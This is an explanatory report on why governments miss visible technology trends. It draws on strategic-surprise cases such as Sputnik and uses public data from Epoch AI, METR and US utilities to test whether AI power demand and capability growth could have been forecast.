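# Why governments miss visible technology trends, and how AI foresight offices could be heard

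## What strategic surprise means and how a warning becomes a decision

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, alarming the American public and press. The plan was public. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes a press conference in Copenhagen in August 1955 at which the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov told about fifty journalists that a satellite could fly within two years. In June 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio* printed the frequencies the satellite would use. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Sputnik for flight*, this was one of several hints that drew little attention in the West outside the intelligence services.

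Scholars of intelligence and foreign policy call such episodes strategic surprises, meaning events or developments that overturn a government's core planning assumptions and force a major response. Most of the cases they study are attacks, such as Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian assault on Israel in 1973 and the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Often someone in the victim's government had evidence of what was coming, but it either never reached the people who could have acted on it or failed to persuade them to act. The political scientist Richard Betts argues that such failures are inevitable. Others try to find where warnings fail, hoping to fix the problem.

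### Surprise without an attacker

Technology can upset a government's plans even when no enemy is involved. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The paper classifies these surprises by the stage of the technology's life at which they occur.

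Emergence, the rarest kind of surprise, is a discovery that changes the science itself, such as penicillin. Governments may also expect a discovery but get its date wrong, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates. People may find an unforeseen use for a familiar device, as when soldiers in Ukraine turned hobby quadcopters into artillery spotters and bombers, or adopt it faster than anyone can write rules for it. A technology's later effects can take decades to appear and cause damage in another field, as with asbestos. Langan Riekhof and Lin add a category for technologies that compound one another's effects, like the internet, the personal computer and the smartphone, and consider these the hardest to forecast. They expect fewer surprises from emergence because research is now so open, and they worry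 more about unplanned uses and long-run effects.

Their test for "strategic" has a weakness, which they acknowledge. It requires a major response, so policymakers partly decide for themselves whether a surprise was strategic, and an upheaval that a government ignores doesn't count. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, avoid this problem by defining surprise only by belief, as how far officials recognise that important events contradict what they had assumed. They can then ask how large the gap was, which features of the event caused it and how widely it spread among analysts and decision-makers, before considering blame or damage. This is a more useful starting point for studying warnings, because a government can be surprised by an event it is well prepared for, or unprepared for one it knew about.

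Whether Sputnik was a strategic surprise depends on whose beliefs one examines. Langan Riekhof and Lin count it as one because Americans did not expect a supposedly backward country to reach orbit first. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, deny that it surprised the government at all. In December 1955, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in a formal National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. Another estimate, in March 1957, moved the date up to 1957. The director of the CIA briefed the president and his National Security Council several times.

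Their argument clears the agency that employed them. Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) identifies the pair as a CIA analyst and a member of the CIA's History Staff, and they were writing in the CIA's own journal. The dated estimates still carry weight. A history published by NASA also confirms one warning, and the response does the administration no credit: on 5 July 1957 the CIA told the Pentagon that a launch might come as early as 17 September, and the officials who heard it showed little interest. (The same memo gave reasons to doubt the date.)

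President Eisenhower expected a Soviet satellite but did not expect it to matter much. His security council had written in May 1955 that the first country into orbit would gain considerable prestige, and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller had called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The administration nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which promised better science, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. The public reaction then pushed the administration to act, and in 1958 the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military research body now called DARPA. In the Hoover categories this was a surprise of consequences, because the president already had information about both emergence and timing.

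### Signals, noise and predictable surprises

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) introduced the usual terms for evidence that precedes a surprise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In 1941 American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves. There were signals of an attack, but they were mixed with a mass of other evidence, bureaucracy slowed them down, and secrecy kept them from people who might have fitted them together. It was easy to tell the signals from the noise only after the attack.

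Collecting more information may therefore not help. Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, reports in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* that studies have often traced failure to poor analysis of information already in hand. She adds that a large amount of confirming evidence can even create doubt, because people wonder why an enemy planning a surprise would make it so obvious.

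The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought the ordinary causes of surprise were even more mundane. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he lists procrastination, drawn-out internal disagreement and dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

Schelling's list goes beyond noise, to cases in which the evidence is plain and people still do nothing. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins gave these a name in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. A predictable surprise is an event that catches an organisation off guard although it already had all the information it needed to foresee the event and its consequences. They identify six marks:

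- Leaders know that the problem exists and will not solve itself.
- Members of the organisation can see it getting worse.
- Fixing it costs money now, while the benefits come later.
- The cost is certain, while the loss it would avert is uncertain, though probably much larger.
- People prefer to leave things as they are.
- A small, vocal group profits from inaction and works to prolong it.

Only the first two marks concern knowledge; the rest concern incentives, which better forecasts do not change. The idea is vulnerable to hindsight. After a disaster, any ignored memo can be counted as "all the information", while memos that predicted disasters which never came are forgotten. Ikani and colleagues provide a fair check on this by noting that officials may have had clear warnings and still had good reason to be surprised, if the source had raised false alarms before or a more authoritative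 source had contradicted it.

### From trend to decision in five steps

A warning about a technology has to pass through five steps before it changes anything. Someone measures a trend, and someone turns the measurement into a forecast. Someone then words the forecast as a warning and delivers it to a person with the power to act. That person believes it. Finally, someone acts, even if the action is a decision to wait, made on good grounds.

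Grabo insists that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind. The decision-maker must receive it, recognize it as a warning, and trust its source enough to act. Warning failures are commonly divided more crudely into two types. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a collection of sixteen case studies whose editors distinguish Type A failures, in which an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, from Type B failures, in which policymakers do not act on the warning. This division identifies whom to blame but is less help in choosing a remedy, because better measurement won't help if the message stops at a switchboard, and a better channel won't help if the reader doesn't believe the message.

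The warning about Sputnik succeeded at some steps and failed at others. Measurement was weak. A later CIA review, which Ryan and Keeley cite, found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. The forecast was right about what the Soviets could do but did not predict that they would do it. Delivery worked for the president but failed for most of Congress, where the CIA had briefed only a small circle of senior members. One congressman outside that circle accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower believed that the satellite was coming but discounted what his advisers said would follow. Herbert Scoville, who had run the CIA's scientific intelligence, later told trainees that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", and he blamed the shortage of facts that would have made the warning credible.

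### Success and failure as matters of degree

Few warnings fail or succeed completely, so a verdict of "intelligence failure" leaves out most of what one would want to know. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study from Leiden University, replaces that verdict with separate judgements on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether the threat assessment was accurate and timely. The process dimension is whether the warning reached the right people in the organisation. The political dimension is receptivity, meaning how willing decision-makers were to take the warning in and consider acting on it. Measurement and forecasting fall under the analytical dimension, delivery under process, and belief and action under the political one.

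Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, a middle grade of moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure. Full success requires that decision-makers receive the warning in time to use it, are receptive to it, understand the outcome it describes, and understand that considering a response is their job. A warning can fully succeed even if the threat materialises. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration fully accepted them.

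She grades three cases as follows.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, as seen by the EU | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

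The American case most clearly shows why the dimensions should be kept apart. Intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. When an FBI agent called the committee that September, the operator transferred him to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and the CIA briefed the White House on Vladimir Putin's role only in August.

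Before Russia annexed Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues in the right forum, but the colleagues dismissed them as hawks on Russia. Britain's pandemic planners had identified the threat of a pandemic but expected the wrong disease. Their 2018 risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the top impact score of five and new infectious diseases a three.

Ikani chose these cases to illustrate the scheme and because they were well documented, so they cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. Borderline grades also require judgement. Applying the scheme to Sputnik shows another limit. The White House, at least, scores well on analysis and process. Its political grade is not obviously bad either, because Ikani allows decision-makers to dismiss a warning on substantive grounds, and Eisenhower had some. He wanted good science and did not want the satellite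 to slow the missile programme. The scheme is a fair way to judge the people who give warnings, but it is a poor guide to whether the decision was wise, because a government can score respectably and still end up in a crisis.

### How a public trend differs from an attack

Ikani and colleagues complain that most work on surprise concerns deliberate deception by states, usually before a military attack, and leaves out slower threats. A public technology trend is an extreme example of the threats this work leaves out.

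Laboratories and companies usually don't hide new technologies, because they have reason to advertise them. Military attackers, by contrast, freely use deception, which Langan Riekhof and Lin call the easiest way to achieve surprise. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for example, Russia disguised its preparations as training exercises. Papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of new technologies, they argue, and the hard part is picking out what will matter. Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI model that shocked policymakers in Washington in 2025 but few AI researchers. Technology trends can still be hard to read because of hype, and a fair number of announced breakthroughs, including cold fusion, do not survive testing.

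A trend also has no date. Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when an attack is imminent or already under way. It is usually tactical warning that prompts officials to act, as the political scientist Erik Dahl has argued, but a trend may never produce one. Schelling remarked that people tend to hold back until they are certain the crisis has come, "which is usually too late". The Bergen AS affair, a case in the collection that Proctor reviews, suggests a way round this. It involved a Russian attempt to obtain critical technology through a business deal. An earlier, more general warning about such purchases had led to a legal framework, so officials already had powers to use when the deal came along.

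An army that might be attacked knows whose job it is to respond. Responsibility for a technology that affects defence, energy, schools and employment at once is split among several ministries, so each may assume that another is handling it, a danger Schelling described. Traditional warning offices are not a natural home for it either. Grabo placed domestic problems outside the remit of the intelligence services and thought specialised trends were best left to experts in each subject. Of Ikani's conditions, a technology warning is therefore most likely to fail the fourth, that decision-makers see the response as their responsibility.

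Much of the literature on surprise attack still applies to technology despite these differences. Officials explain away what they assume cannot happen, urgent business crowds out distant dangers, and messages get lost between departments. Warnings also lose value with delay. Because laws, training and infrastructure take years, a technology warning may stop being useful long before the technology's effects are visible. Methods for detecting deception and predicting when and where an attack will come are less useful here. The old remedy of declassifying and sharing secrets also matters less when the evidence is already published.

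Reading a rival's intentions still matters somewhat, because states watch each other's technology and respond. In July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite, which gave the Soviet rocket designer Sergei Korolev an argument for his own project and a deadline to beat. Two years later, according to Siddiqi, Korolev moved Sputnik's launch two days earlier because the title of an American conference paper made him think the United States was about to launch first. A forecaster who extended the Soviet trend without allowing for the American announcement would have missed one of the main reasons for the trend's speed.

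## Turning public trends into forecasts of AI capability and power demand

In March 2026, as the United States struggled to find enough electricity for AI, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood argues that the bottleneck "could have been anticipated years earlier" if a small office had been tracking the growth of computing and extending the obvious trends. The data for such a forecast are public, so anyone can build one and see how far the claim holds.

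### Doubling times and straight lines

The method is trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending a measured past rate of change. It suits quantities that grow by the same proportion every year. They follow the formula

Q(t) = Q0 × 2^(t/T)

Here Q0 is the starting amount, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts (MW) and doubles its draw every year will need 10 × 2³, or 80 MW, after three years. Researchers often give a yearly growth factor instead. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of that factor, so fivefold growth a year gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

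On an ordinary graph, steady doubling looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical, and people who judge it by eye tend to guess too low. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). The formula becomes log₂Q = log₂Q0 + t/T, which is a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the pace of growth has changed. Forecasters fit a line to past data and extend it.

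A trend line that closely fits past data can give false confidence in a forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI, fitted a trend line to the power that 45 leading models released since 2010 drew during training. Power rose 2.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. That interval reflects uncertainty about the average growth rate in the past. It leaves out the chance that companies run short of money, chips or building sites next year, which the forecaster has to judge from other evidence.

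### A worked example: power for one training run

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, on thousands of chips that run for weeks or months. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute. It equals the power the chips draw, times their efficiency (calculations per unit of energy), times the duration of the run. Turned round, that gives

power = compute ÷ (efficiency × duration)

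and the yearly growth factors obey the same division. Past models show it at work. Between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute rose about 17-fold and its estimates of power about sixfold. Efficiency and duration together therefore rose nearly threefold in under two years.

A forecast can take the current growth rate of compute from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable at a given time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's work with EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, put compute growth at four- to fivefold a year and also provides the other rates. Leading AI chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a broader set of chips 26%. Training runs have lengthened by 26% to 50%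 a year, but many already exceed 100 days and companies want quick results, so Epoch AI expects them to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year from now on.

Grok 3 has the largest power draw in Epoch AI's table of past models, at about 110 MW. Projecting three years of growth from Grok 3 gives a forecast for February 2028.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, growth per year | 4× | 5× | 5× |
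| Efficiency, growth per year | 1.40× | 1.40× | 1.26× |
| Duration, growth per year | 1.20× | 1.15× | 1.10× |
| Power, growth per year | 2.4× | 3.1× | 3.6× |
| Largest run, February 2028 | 1.5 GW | 3.3 GW | 5.2 GW |

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The fast case grows only one and a half times as quickly as the slow one but is three and a half times as large after three years, so small disagreements about growth rates lead to large disagreements about how many power stations are needed.

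The table leaves out the power companies save by training with shorter, less precise numbers. This practice cut power needs about eightfold in ten years, and Epoch AI expects the savings to continue. Its own fuller forecast is therefore lower, with power growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from the same start to reach 1.2 to 2.7 GW in February 2028. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the white paper from the joint work, extends the forecast to 2030, when the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW.

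Data centre construction offers a check on these forecasts that doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any site that could host a training run in early 2028 should already be under construction. As of November 2026, the largest that Epoch AI knows of is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 GW for computing hardware and perhaps 2.7 GW including cooling, and it is not due until the second quarter of 2028. The middle and fast cases could therefore happen only if a company spread one run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, so this is possible, but the need for it makes the lower half of the table more likely.

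The limit on how long training runs can last is harder to account for. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, companies can either add chips faster, which makes power demand grow more quickly, or accept slower growth in compute. The limit could push the forecast up or down, and the formula doesn't determine which.

### Why companies keep buying compute

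AI's power demand is rising because companies are using more compute, and they are doing so because more compute has reliably produced better models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that their prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. Ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. This gain was small but predictable across many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how well a far larger model would perform before paying to train it.

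*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that the compute developers used had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Later estimates show that the trend continued. Epoch AI studied many more models and recommended a figure of four- to fivefold, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses public data on more than 500 machines, gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010. An analyst who used the 2022 figure would have slightly underestimated growth.

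Mahmood speaks of "tracking compute scaling laws", which conflates scaling laws with the growth of compute over time. A scaling law relates compute to a model's error, but doesn't predict when developers will use more compute or how much they will spend on it. The forecast that compute would keep growing fourfold a year also assumed that investors would keep paying for it, which nobody in 2022 could have inferred from a scaling law.

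The trend did break for individual products. Each main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, at least in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Staying on trend would have required about 10^27 calculations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning gave similar gains with much less compute. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

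Between 2023 and 2025, a forecaster who extended the GPT series would have been badly wrong about the next GPT model, while one who extended the average of all leading models would have been about right. Neither choice was obviously correct beforehand.

### Measuring data centres from outside

Electricity demand is easier to observe than spending on a single model, because data centres are large and hot and need permits. Epoch AI compiled *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by finding sites through company announcements and news reports, then studying satellite images and planning documents. Where the researchers know the type and number of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise they estimate capacity from the visible cooling equipment. They say the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity about 80% of the time.

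The largest site in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. The record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. We can use these rates to check the worked example. They are equivalent to 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, respectively, so computing capacity per megawatt rises by a little over 40% a year, almost exactly the separately measured improvement in chips.

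Total capacity is much less certain. Epoch AI and EPRI's 2025 forecast put US AI capacity at about 5 GW and assumed that this was half the world total, which implies about 10 GW worldwide. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world total was about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. A few months of growth is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, so the two figures probably differ in what they count. A forecaster who knew the doubling time exactly could still be wrong by a factor of three if the starting total, Q0, was wrong.

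### The length of tasks AI can complete

Compute and power are inputs, but governments usually want to know what the resulting AI systems can do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is described in its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent, which is a model that can use tools to work through many steps by itself, then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task took a human. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

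A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

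In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019, and every 130.8 days for models since 2023. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 48 and the faster one by about 330.

By November the faster line was ahead. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about one human working week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

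METR's estimates become less reliable when its test saturates, meaning that models pass nearly everything in it. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is then longer than most of METR's tasks, so the estimate depends on a few results on the longest ones. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how saturation affected Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range runs from barely better than the previous model to more than a working week. METR's November update added much longer tasks, so it can again measure some longer horizons, until models pass those tasks too.

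*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but testing this requires data that METR has not released. For now, forecasters can trust the growth rate more than the horizon estimates, which is a problem for policies that depend on when AI reaches a particular level.

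### Could a small office have foreseen the energy shortage?

In mid-2022, a US government analyst could have forecast the power demand of AI training from public information alone. Published figures showed compute growing fourfold a year, and chip efficiency had been improving steadily for decades. Dividing compute growth by efficiency growth, with an allowance for longer training runs, gives power growth of about 2.2-fold a year. The most power-hungry run in Epoch AI's table at that point was GPT-3's, at 4.8 MW. Extrapolating from there gives 1 GW in about 2029. Epoch AI's later growth rates, applied from Grok 3, give 2027. The analyst's date would have been a year or two late, but the analyst could have told the government in 2022 that a single AI project would need as much electricity as a large city.

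This supports Mahmood's sentence well, and better than one might expect given that it was written after the fact. But the analyst would have struggled to defend the forecast in 2022. No frontier model in Epoch AI's table matched GPT-3's power draw until GPT-4, almost three years later, so a sceptical superior could have pointed out that the line was flat. Even in spring 2023, extending a line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone would have given about 50 MW for February 2025, less than half of what Grok 3 drew.

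Extending other public trends would have produced poor forecasts. Quarterly additions of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. An office that extended this rate for two more years would have forecast a 36-fold rise by the end of 2025. Growth slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, so the actual rise was about sixfold. The institute's phrase "obvious trends" fits the trend that held, but an office working at the time would have had to choose among several that looked equally obvious.

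A training run is also only part of the demand. By 2025, AI's electricity was split roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models for users. The last share depends on how many people use AI, and forecasters in mid-2022 had no usage trend to extrapolate because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

Finally, a power shortage depends on both demand and supply, and trends in compute describe only demand. Epoch AI says its power forecast does not model supply constraints in detail. Someone forecasting a bottleneck in 2022 would have had to predict how fast utilities, regulators and gas-turbine makers would respond, which is different work from extrapolating trends in compute. It is also debatable whether AI faces a serious shortage. In December 2025 Epoch AI published a newsletter on why power "is less of a bottleneck than you think".

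A small office could have predicted, to within a year or two, when demand would reach a given scale, but not a shortage in a particular year. That may be enough for electricity, because it would have justified looking at permits and grid connections early, which costs little if the demand arrives late.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI capability have a longer record than forecasts of its power use, and recently most of them have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd has a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he also reports that one of his own forecasts was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,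 by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters with the best record on world events did worse than AI experts, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. These problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

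Todd's account of his own errors bears on the hindsight claim. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old average, so he often forecast a pace between the two. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. Within weeks she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

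Still, not all errors have been in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a rapid path to superhuman AI and made many predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year.

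The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises growth over two years from 21-fold to 64-fold. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

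Their date therefore depended on a threshold that nobody knows how to set. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation. In that August update, they added other methods and hardly changed their dates.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a lot in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They all now think that an AI researcher good enough for a company to dismiss its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. They took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model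 had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Outsiders cannot fully check that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR thought any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold was plausible, and much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways. Outsiders can still estimate compute and power, but only a company and its invited assessors could see the trend that moved these forecasters most.

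### From a measured capability to its effects

Forecasters can predict a test score correctly and still not know how AI will affect an economy or an army. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers resemble new hires more than experienced staff. Most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can grade. Agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

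AI's effects on society have come more slowly than the gains in its scores. Todd presents evidence that capability forecasts were too low, but notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Surveyed researchers also expect a long delay between capability and its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a survey whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The previous survey's dates were 2060 and 2164. The wording of the questions alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

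RAND's reviewers, who used language models to write most of their first draft, consider AI forecasting immature. Too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to know which forecasters to trust. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and models may have seen the test questions in training. Even colleagues who use the same definitions and data forecast widely different dates.

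The reviewers argue that trends in compute have predictive value because they follow from hardware costs and from investors' willingness to risk their own money. For the arrival of human-level AI, they recommend treating forecasts as scenarios, meaning possible futures against which a government tests its plans. They want agencies to prepare for both early and late arrivals of advanced AI, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

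## Where governments were surprised by AI and where they were not

A government could have known about any public trend, but it was still surprised if its officials did not expect it at the time. The record of expectations is unusually good for electricity, because American utilities and grid operators file peak demand forecasts every year with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the national regulator.

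### Electricity demand in the United States

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, added up these filings for the consultancy Grid Strategies.

| Year of filing | Forecast growth in US summer peak over the next five years | Multiple of the previous year's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW | |
| 2023 | 38 GW | 1.6× |
| 2024 | 64 GW | 1.7× |
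| 2025 | 166 GW | 2.6× |

The compute used to train frontier models grew steadily over this period, so a change in that trend can't explain the revisions. Utilities base their forecasts largely on customers' requests in their own territory and on assumptions about how many projects will go ahead. A national trend in AI affects these forecasts only after a developer has picked a site and applied for power. Even in 2025, no public utility forecast counted AI as a separate category. Planners had also been right for more than two decades to expect little growth. In the 2010s, American electricity use rose by 0.2% a year.

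The federal government had stopped counting too. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, published a study of data centres' electricity use in 2016, when the total was flat. Congress called for an update in the Energy Act of 2020, but the lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* did not come out until December 2024, seven years after consumption began to rise. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Data Center Electricity Demand Projected to Double or Triple by 2028*, consumption held at about 60 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year until 2016. It began to rise in 2017, as servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI, became more common. By 2023 it had reached 176 TWh, or 4.4% of national consumption.

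Berkeley Lab (2025) expects data centres to use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Averaged over the year, that is 17 to 46 GW more than in 2023. In their 2022 filings, planners had expected demand from all uses combined to grow by 24 GW by 2027.

To make a useful load forecast, planners would have had to count AI servers separately and extrapolate only their demand. Applying the 2.2-fold yearly growth in training power to the 76 TWh that all American data centres used in 2018 would have given about 3,900 TWh for 2023, nearly the whole country's consumption. The true total grew about 18% a year, because AI was still a small part of the load. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen came close to a separate AI forecast in mid-2024, when they used expected shipments of data-centre chips to project 65 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030. In that year's filings, planners forecast 64 GW of growth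 from all sources.

The official forecasts then probably overshot. In 2024 Grid Strategies had thought them too low and, according to Utility Dive (2024), believed the industry lacked a clear understanding of how much power data centres would need. A year later, data centres accounted for about 90 GW of the 166 GW forecast, and Wilson and colleagues consider that share roughly 25 GW too high. In *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, Howland (2026) quotes James Burke, the head of the power company Vistra, who blames speculation by developers for inflated connection queues, especially in Texas. Vistra sells electricity and would gain from high demand, so his scepticism carries some weight. Both errors arose in the first two of the five steps, measurement and forecasting. Planners who rely on applications will see demand late when developers have not yet applied, and will overestimate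 it when developers apply for more than they will build.

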